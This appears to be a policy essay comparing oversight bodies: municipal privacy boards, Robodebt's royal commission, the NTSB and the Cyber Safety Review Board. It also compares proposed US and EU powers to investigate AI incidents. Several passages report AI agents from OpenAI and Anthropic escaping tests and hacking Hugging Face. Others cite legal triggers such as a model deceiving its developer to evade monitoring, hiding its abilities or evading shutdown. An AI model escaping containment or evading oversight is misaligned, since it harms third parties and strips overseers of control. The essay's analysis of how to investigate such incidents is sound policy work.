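In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors and cameras, mainly to study traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that the lights contained cameras, then began using the footage in investigations without telling the public. Residents protested, and the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant rights group that opposed the cameras, also reports that they helped the police investigate a fatal shooting and that their footage later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

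The dispute led the city council to pass a surveillance law, the TRUST ordinance, and create a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board. City departments must submit surveillance technology to the board for advice and then to the council for a decision.

The board's first big test came in June 2023, when the police wanted new streetlight cameras with automated licence plate readers, which record passing vehicles in a searchable database. The board voted unanimously to advise the council to reject the plan, but OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023) notes that two members who had drafted an opinion supporting the police were absent. KPBS's *San Diego advisory board says ‘no’ to streetlight camera plan* (2023) quotes a member who said the police had not explained who would have access to the recordings or what the supplier could do with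 them. The police said they had responded to more than 100 questions and requests from the board and residents, according to the City of San Diego's *Council Committee Advances SDPD's Smart Streetlight, License Plate Recognition Technology Proposal* (2023). The council approved the plan in August.

#### Narrowing the law

The council also began to loosen the ordinance. The original version gave departments a year to get their existing technology approved, but the city had identified more than 300 items that needed review. In 2023 the council extended the deadline by three years.

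In January 2024 San Diego exempted police databases, security cameras at city buildings and many everyday applications from its surveillance law. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reports that the original law had covered even Google Maps and newsletter software, so some narrowing made sense. But the city had also been slow to carry out the law. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) found that only one technology had completed the whole process and that a seat on the board had long been vacant. That January the council did reject a proposal from the mayor's office to cut the board's time for each review from 90 days to 60, after board members testified that this would be unworkable.

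One late amendment exempted software that analyses data the police are already allowed to collect. In December 2025 the police used an exemption of this kind to buy Flock Nova, which combines information from different police sources. They did not tell the board, the council or the public. The supplier, Flock Safety, also ran the city's licence plate readers. According to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026), the board's chair, Tim Blood, did not dispute the legal decision but wanted members to hear about such purchases before the city signed the contract. The police said they weren't using the software and had no plans to add licence plate data to it.

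The police had also used an emergency clause in July 2024 to put streetlight cameras in 23 additional places before the city's Pride celebrations and Comic-Con, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024). Both events are annual, so the police probably could have asked for approval earlier, unless they had learned of a specific threat.

#### A second refusal, then a reversal

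In November 2025 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board unanimously advised the city council to stop using license plate readers until the police made several changes. The board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) shows why expert volunteers can be useful. Members noticed that nobody at the city seemed to be reading Flock's security audits, and that the one Flock had provided did not cover privacy. They also warned that the city had no practical way to check independently who had access to its data, which was stored on Amazon's servers. Their proposed remedy was a written assurance from Flock, which would still have left the city relying on Flock's word.

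At the same meeting, the board backed a revised police policy on the readers, on condition that the police make further changes. The board had already influenced that policy. In June, police lieutenant McAndrew (2025) had told the board in *Update on Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR) Use Policy and Audit Improvements* that the department had reviewed the rules on the board's recommendation. The police chief later told the council that the resulting changes to audits, public reports and data sharing "were not symbolic".

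On 9 December the council voted 5 to 3 to approve continued use of the plate readers, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025). Most of the council supported the contract again in mid-2026.

That majority did not last. One supporter changed sides in October because residents feared that immigration agents would use the cameras. On 12 November 2026, KPBS, a local broadcaster, reported that the police had used Flock to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Raul Campillo, the council member who had proposed the software exemption, withdrew his support. Four days later, the council voted 7–0 to end the programme, with two members absent. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of KPBS's report, adds that the mayor had promised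 not to veto the decision.

The board had advised rejection more than three years earlier, but it deserves only a small share of the credit. Reporters exposed the misuse, campaigners filled the meetings, and federal immigration raids made many more people afraid of the cameras. The board's four urgent conditions in 2025 covered checks on Flock, replies to residents' complaints, and the division of duties between the police and the city's IT department. It isn't clear that these conditions would have stopped the police themselves from misusing the readers.

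The ordinance probably mattered more than the board's votes. It requires the council to review approved technologies every year, so members could take up the contract as part of a scheduled report and move the discussion forward from December. The campaigners who helped create the ordinance did not need seats on the board to benefit from that rule.

### Oakland's longer record

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a project to protect the city's port. In 2013 the city planned to expand the center into a hub for camera and sensor feeds from across Oakland. After months of protest, the city council confined it to the port in March 2014. A temporary committee wrote privacy rules for the project, and in 2016 the council set up a permanent commission. The mayor and council members each appoint one of its nine members.

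The commission was influential in its early years. It helped shape a 2018 law requiring council approval for surveillance technology, then supported a 2019 ban on facial recognition and a 2021 ban on predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime. The police did not own a facial recognition system when the council banned the technology, so the ban was easier to accept than losing a tool they used every day. Even so, the ban has bound every police chief since, and it would have been easier to buy a system before anyone objected.

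Licence plate readers were a harder test, because the police already relied on them. In 2025 the department asked for a two-year contract with Flock worth about $2.25 million. Most of the commissioners voted against it that October, largely because they feared federal agencies would obtain the data. Brian Hofer, who had long chaired the commission, had left by November, when his nonprofit sued the city for allegedly sharing plate data. A council committee split evenly on the contract, but the full council approved it 7–1 in December with additional restrictions on data sharing.

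Oakland therefore entered 2026 with the contract its commission had opposed, which was due to run until late 2027. The commission may have helped bring about the restrictions, but Hofer's lawsuit and hours of public testimony had also put pressure on the council. The lawsuit suggests that years of working closely with the city had not made Hofer compliant. Like Starbuck's lawsuit against Meta, it gave a critic some leverage that an advisory role does not.

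### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam's Participation Council consists mainly of welfare recipients and their representatives. It existed before the city built its algorithm, so overseeing the algorithm was a new task for an established body. The background was a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Algorithmic risk scores contributed to the false accusations, which disproportionately harmed people with foreign backgrounds.

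City officials wanted to show that a fairer system was possible. Their algorithm, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and sent the suspicious ones to investigators. The officials consulted outside experts, left out obvious characteristics such as nationality, and tested the model for bias. An early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, so the developers adjusted the training data.

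The Participation Council opposed Smart Check anyway. Its members doubted that a small amount of fraud justified treating applicants as suspects, and they did not trust the city to remove the bias. The city thanked them for their advice but still ran a three-month pilot in 2023. This is close to the consultation rung on Arnstein's ladder, because officials had to hear the objection but could proceed regardless.

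In the pilot, the bias returned in a different form, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The model also led to more investigations without finding problems any better than caseworkers did. The city abandoned it in November 2023.

The city seems to have stopped the pilot because of these results, not directly because of the members' objections. But the Participation Council had correctly identified the risk of bias, and its opposition would have made a disappointing pilot harder to defend. The city deserves some credit for measuring the outcome honestly and stopping when it could have adjusted the model again. Another version might have worked, but the members' moral objection would still have applied, since even a perfectly unbiased model treats people asking for help as suspects.

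### How often did a refusal change the decision?

The New York task force never voted on a particular system. The other three advisory bodies opposed major proposals in four well-documented cases.

| Advice | Next decision | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, June 2023: reject new streetlight cameras and plate readers | Council approved them | Council ended both programmes in November 2026 |
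| San Diego, November 2025: stop using plate readers until the police make changes | Council continued them, 5–3 | Same vote in November 2026 |
| Oakland, October 2025: reject the Flock contract | Council approved it, 7–1 | Contract due to run until late 2027 |
| Amsterdam, before the 2023 pilot: abandon Smart Check | City ran the pilot | City dropped it after poor results |

None of the four refusals changed the next decision. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, confirm that San Diego eventually gave up both technologies its board had opposed. Amsterdam also gave up its algorithm, and both cities stopped after new evidence of a problem appeared. The advisers were therefore better at predicting problems than at influencing decisions, though the police misuse that ended San Diego's programme was not quite the problem its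 board had emphasised.

Four cases are too few for a reliable rate. If such refusals changed the next decision 30% of the time, advisers would lose four in a row about 24% of the time (0.7^4). The cases are also famous because the disputes reached a public decision. The table would not include a police department that withdraws a proposal after a hostile meeting, or one that never submits a proposal because it expects a refusal.

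Counting only refusals also leaves out most of the routine work. In April 2025, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) recommended approving the police report with modifications. Counting how many such changes the police made would better measure the board's everyday influence, but as with Meta's 75%, some of the changes may already have been planned.

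### Should elected councils be free to overrule advisers?

Unlike privacy boards, city councils answer to voters. San Diego's council had to consider unsolved crimes and an understaffed police force as well as privacy, and the city's privacy board admitted that weighing the drawbacks of plate readers against their benefits was especially difficult. In December 2025 the council heard from more than 100 speakers and debated for over two hours before it rejected the board's advice. A volunteer board with a veto could have ended the programme sooner, but it could just as easily have blocked a useful one, and voters could not have removed its members.

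This is a good defence of the council's vote, so overruling the board is weak evidence of co-optation. It is a much poorer defence of keeping advisers uninformed, because secrecy in both cities also made it harder for elected representatives to do their job. When the San Diego police bought Flock Nova, the elected council did not know about it either. Council member Henry Foster told Axios that the police's use of the exemption had been "intentional and planned". In New York, officials withheld the list from a task force that the city council had created to advise it.

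The exemptions are harder to judge, since San Diego's elected council approved them openly, 6–2. But a council that exempts a whole category of technology cannot know what the police will later buy within it. Blood's proposal to involve the board before the city decides that a purchase is exempt would address this problem without giving the board a veto. Councils could also commit to publishing their reason for rejecting each recommendation, so voters could compare it with what happened afterwards.

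### Robodebt and compelled evidence

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what investigators can learn when officials must answer their questions. From 2015, the government used an automated system to look for welfare overpayments. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and, where it lacked better information, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. Entitlement depended on actual income in each fortnight, so this method could make people appear to owe money they did not owe.

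Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July, when the Australian tax year begins, and December, then lost her job and honestly claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging would make it look as though she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had earned nothing. The government would then demand some of her benefits back, and she would have to find old payslips to prove it wrong.

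The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people in this way. It stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. It later settled a class action. A new government appointed a royal commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The commission could summon witnesses and demand documents, with penalties for anyone who refused.

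Earlier reviews had been much less successful. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the scheme's letters and treatment of people but did not resolve whether the scheme was legal. Ministers refused to give a Senate inquiry the government's legal advice.

The royal commission obtained that advice and published its contents. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. A private law firm reached a similar conclusion in 2018, but officials left its advice as a draft and did not act on it. The commission also found that officials had misled the ombudsman. An advisory panel would probably have received the same assurances as the ombudsman and been even less able to test them.

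The commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison denied this. A sealed chapter referred individuals to other authorities for possible action.

The consequences for officials were slow and fairly mild. In September 2024 the public service regulator found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. Some of those still in government service faced fines or demotion, but nobody lost a job as a result, and the regulator could not punish people who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the six people referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector found that its head had a conflict of interest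 and had not properly stepped aside.

The government accepted nearly all of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, but refused to change the rule that keeps cabinet documents from public view. Like British inquiries, the commission disbanded once it had reported, so it could not check whether officials kept their promises. But lawyers for Robodebt's victims used its evidence to reopen their settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

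The royal commission began almost three years after averaging had ended, so it cannot have stopped the scheme. It also existed only because an election had brought in a government that had opposed Robodebt and stood to gain from exposing its predecessor's mistakes. The ministers responsible for the scheme, by contrast, had refused even to show the Senate their legal advice.

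## Legal powers to investigate

The Robodebt commission was set up only after a change of government, but a permanent investigator does not have to wait for one. The law that creates it also sets out what happens if an operator refuses to cooperate.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, then made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for aircraft and approves their designs. The NTSB does neither, so it has no approvals of its own to defend when it investigates a crash. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party.

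After a crash, NTSB investigators can enter the site, take control of the wreckage and decide who may touch it. They can also inspect a company's records and test its equipment. If someone refuses to cooperate, the NTSB can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. It publishes its final report and much of the evidence without needing the manufacturer's consent.

The NTSB has only about 400 staff and cannot employ an expert on every engine and flight computer, so it relies on manufacturers and others for technical knowledge through what it calls the party system. The lead investigator invites organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to lend engineers, who work in small groups under NTSB staff. Only the FAA has a right to take part. So when a Boeing aircraft crashes, Boeing engineers usually help establish what went wrong.

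Several rules limit the parties' ability to bias the investigation. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party, and parties may not release information about the investigation without permission. Parties can propose conclusions in writing, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the five members vote on the cause. The parties also watch each other. For example, a pilots' union has good reason to object if a manufacturer tries to blame the crew.

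In 1994, a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. Boeing argued that the evidence pointed to the pilots, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder. After more than four years, the NTSB concluded that the rudder had probably moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. The FAA later ordered airlines to install a redesigned rudder control system.

Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, reviewed the party system for the NTSB around 2000 and warned that parties facing very large lawsuits have a motive to steer an investigation. They wanted the NTSB to draw more on universities and government laboratories. Victims' families cannot be parties, so a manufacturer can learn about the evidence well before the people who may sue it.

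The NTSB can also expel a party from an investigation. In 2018, while it was investigating a fatal crash in California involving Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla published its own claims about the driver's conduct. The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation, though Tesla said it had withdrawn first. The NTSB continued without Tesla, and in 2020 it named Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction as causes. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI could have ended METR and Redwood's investigation.

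Even so, the NTSB has legal power only to gather evidence. Its chairman complained in 2020 that Tesla had never replied to safety recommendations from 2017, and the NTSB could not force it to reply.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the US government's attempt to create an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board for hacking. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Its members were federal officials and security experts from industry, including a Google executive as deputy chair. It had no subpoena power, so companies could decline to answer its questions.

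The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior American officials' email. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and needed to overhaul its security culture. The report also revealed that Microsoft had admitted to the board in November 2023 that a public explanation of the theft was wrong, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

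The correction is good evidence of influence, since Microsoft had left the error in place for months. The larger reforms are harder to attribute to the report. Microsoft tied part of its executives' pay to security soon after the report, but it had begun a company-wide security programme five months before it was published.

A body without subpoenas or binding power had therefore written a harsher report than many bodies that have both. But Microsoft had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. The hackers had read the commerce secretary's email, and the government was both the victim and a major customer, so Microsoft could have lost a lot of business by refusing. At a Senate hearing that January, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that subpoenas would help where a company has profits to protect (The Washington Times, 2024). The newspaper also noted that members without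 conflicts of interest would be hard to find, because security experts often move between government and industry. The Google executive stepped aside from the Microsoft review for this reason.

The Department of Homeland Security had already asked Congress to establish the board in law. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which Congress did not pass, would have kept seats for outside experts, including people from software suppliers, but required them to serve in a personal capacity.

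In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the board's members, ending their investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies. The order covered all of the department's advisory committees, so it is poor evidence of retaliation for the board's criticism of Microsoft. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an essay on AI legislation, attributes the NTSB's survival for six decades, compared with the board's three years, to the NTSB's basis in law.

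Members of a body that the government can abolish at will may still be fearless while it lasts, particularly if they have other jobs to return to. But a company under investigation can wait for the body to be abolished, and has less reason to worry about the next report or about anyone checking whether it followed the last one's recommendations.

A statute protects an oversight body less than it once did. President Donald Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair in May 2025, although the law allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the Supreme Court ended such protections against removal for agency officials in 2026. A president can therefore replace NTSB officials much more easily, but only Congress can abolish the agency or take away its subpoena power.

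### Incident reports in three states

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to the government, but leave most of the investigating to the developers.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they hacked Hugging Face, so whether OpenAI had to report the attack would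 depend on a debatable reading of the deception clause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and cuts the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law takes effect at the same time and requires independent audits from 2028, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as the main difference from the other two laws. A yearly audit can reveal what a company left out of an incident report, but it may come many months after the logs would have been most useful.

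### The bills in Congress

American lawmakers introduced several bills after the Hugging Face attack. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that this Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. They are still worth comparing because sponsors often reintroduce their bills.

#### Private auditors with legal access

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would close the gap in California's law by requiring developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. But it would also override the three state laws on incident reports, audits and transparency, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

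The incident report would have to include only the date, the reason the event qualified as an incident, and whether the company was using the model internally. Officials could ask for more by regulation. *Congress moves at tech pace* is otherwise favorable to the bill but criticizes it for giving officials no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents.

Private auditors would have better access than the officials. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The auditors could see unredacted records, use the company's systems and question its staff. A company that refused could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The auditors would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and describe any limits on their work. Apollo's researchers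 at OpenAI would benefit greatly from these terms.

The company would still choose and pay its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old audit rules. One clause in the FRONTIER Act might help. An auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. This would give auditors a good reason to report problems in writing.

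The commerce secretary could also suspend a model, including one that only the company's own staff use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding of danger. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack caused far less harm than that, although an official might argue that the same agents could have done much worse.

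The sponsors' earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gave developers 15 days to report but was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in two respects. It let the government order an extra audit after a critical incident, a power that does not appear in the sponsors' summary of the later bill. It also protected whistleblowers from retaliation, which the later bill does not do.

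#### Powers to stop or test a model

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July. The bill focuses on stopping dangerous models. It would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). The triggers include at least ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, and a model hiding its abilities or evading a shutdown. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

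This is more binding power than the NTSB has ever had, but the bill does not create an independent investigator. A secretary deciding whether to shut down a model would depend heavily on what the company reported about it. The bill would at least require companies to keep forensic records of incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Without such a rule, the evidence may be gone by the time someone investigates.

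Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a different plan on 21 July (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the government's standards institute. Five federal officials would each choose members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Members would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes that benefit their employers. The board would design tests and recommend good practice, but it would not investigate accidents and could not issue subpoenas.

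Warner's bill would compel companies to provide some evidence, but to the National Security Agency (NSA). A company would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model, including the numerical weights that make it work, at least 21 days before release. The minimum fine for not doing so is $100,000 a day, which a company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The rule covers only models that a company is about to release, so it would not have applied to the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

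Incident reports under the same bill would be voluntary and confidential, and officials would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. Some companies might share more on those terms, but the ones with the most to hide could decline to report.

Before the attack, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a tougher bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Legisletter's *AI regulation* describes it as a plan for mandatory risk assessments reviewed by federal evaluators. The Department of Energy would run the tests and could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A company that refused could not release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department could learn a lot about a model this way, but the bill mainly covers testing before release, and accidents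 are harder to study than failed tests.

#### Two review boards

The closest copy of the NTSB is Senator Ed Markey's proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, described in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, employ its own engineers and study near misses, but it would not assign legal blame.

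Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. Its right to investigate the Hugging Face attack might therefore depend on whether a website that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure. A company that wanted to delay the investigation could take that question to court.

Markey, a Democrat, introduced this bill in September. In November, after a series of technology outages, a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Support from both parties improves the proposal's chances of passing. But the Cyber Safety Review Board had a similar name and distinguished members, so the new bill's subpoena clause and its rules on who can dismiss members are more important to examine than the board's name or membership.

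White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members of the House panel suggested on 2 December that existing legislation might be enough. They have a point, since the Federal Trade Commission can already demand documents from companies and the FBI can investigate hacking. But neither agency has the NTSB's specific duty to explain an accident to the public. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats are planning their own investigations. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party usually controls their use and may lose interest once news coverage fades.

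Critics who leave a company can also influence legislation. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill prompted largely by a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

### The European Commission

The European Commission already has powers that American lawmakers are still debating. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

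On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month. Both companies have disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The Commission had reportedly asked them in the autumn how they contain and test their models.

The companies may argue that the law does not apply. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the escaped agents. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, and that breaking into another company's servers counts as such conditions. It could also point out that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public.

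The Commission also differs from the NTSB in that it can punish the companies it investigates. A company's lawyers will read every answer before the Commission sees it, and engineers may share much less than they would with an investigator who cannot fine anyone.

### The powers compared

| Body or law | Who appoints the members? | Who pays? | What can they see without the company's consent? | Can they publish without its approval? | What must the company do when they object? |
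|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | President, with Senate confirmation | Congress | Wreckage, records and witnesses, by subpoena | Yes | Nothing |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–25 | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Only what others chose to share | Yes, through the department | Nothing |
| Markey's board (bill) | President, with Senate confirmation | Federal government | Evidence from witnesses, by subpoena | Its reviews are independent | Nothing directly; it assigns no blame |
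| FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors (bill) | The company, from a licensed list | The company | Unredacted records, staff and systems | They report directly to the government | Obey any suspension that the commerce secretary orders |
| Warner's Risk Board (bill) | Five federal officials | Federal government | Nothing from companies; the NSA gets models before release | Yes, for its guidance | Nothing |
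| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No board; the homeland security secretary decides | Federal government | Incident reports | No provision for a public investigation | Slow or stop the model if ordered |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | No board; the Department of Energy runs the tests | Federal government | Code, data and weights | Reports to Congress | Keep the model off the market until it complies |
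| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | EU budget | Documents, and the model for testing | Yes, except for business secrets | Comply or risk a fine |

The American proposals give cabinet secretaries the strongest powers to stop a model, and only Markey's bill gives subpoena power to an independent board. Separating the power to investigate from the power to stop a model makes sense if the investigator's findings reach the official who can act on them, as the NTSB's reach the FAA. It would work badly if Congress passed the power to stop models without creating the investigator.

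### The case for a federal AI investigator

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, has argued for a federal investigator with subpoena power. The proposal complements METR's call for independent root-cause investigations. METR's investigators have the technical skill but could not make OpenAI answer questions, and an investigator with subpoena power would need that skill to know which logs to request.

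Companies will object that an investigator could leak secrets worth billions. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that people in the industry had already criticised the audits and data sharing in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. Aviation law has a workable answer to a similar problem. It forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI investigator could likewise describe what an agent did and keep the model's design confidential. Some details would still have to be cut, but the investigator rather than the company would choose them.

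A shortage of experts is a harder problem, because AI companies pay far more than the government. A party system like the NTSB's would help. The OpenAI investigation already resembled one, since the company's own researchers answered questions. The main difference is that OpenAI was in charge. Under the NTSB's system, a government investigator would have led the work, and Hugging Face could have joined as another party with good reason to challenge OpenAI's account.

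Companies may also report less if they expect punishment. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that airline staff who promptly report a near miss usually escape discipline, and Markey's board would follow the same principle. Courts hearing claims for damages cannot use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence, although they can use many of the facts it uncovers. This lets investigators explain an accident while leaving victims free to sue.

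Leniency alone will not persuade every company to report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting an escaped agent would cost a company $20 million in lost business, while hiding the escape for 60 days would risk a $60 million fine at the FRONTIER Act's maximum rate of $1 million a day. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is $6 million, so a company that cares only about money hides the escape. If the chance is 50%, the expected fine is $30 million and the company reports. Employees are often the people most likely to reveal a hidden incident, so the bill may weaken its own reporting rule by omitting whistleblower protection.

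The industry could capture a new investigator as well. A body that cannot write rules or grant licences has fewer favours to give, so it is a less attractive target than a regulator. But its staff would come from a small field in which many people have worked for an AI company or hope to. Fixed terms and a ban on quick moves into industry would reduce the influence of job offers, but they would do less to stop investigators from adopting the industry's way of thinking.

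Speed may be the biggest practical difficulty. NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and by then an AI company could have replaced the model several times. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes, and an AI investigator could do the same, but only if the evidence still exists. METR and Redwood could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Even before Congress agrees on who should investigate, it would be useful to have a law requiring companies to preserve such a model's logs and keep the model in a form that an investigator could safely run.
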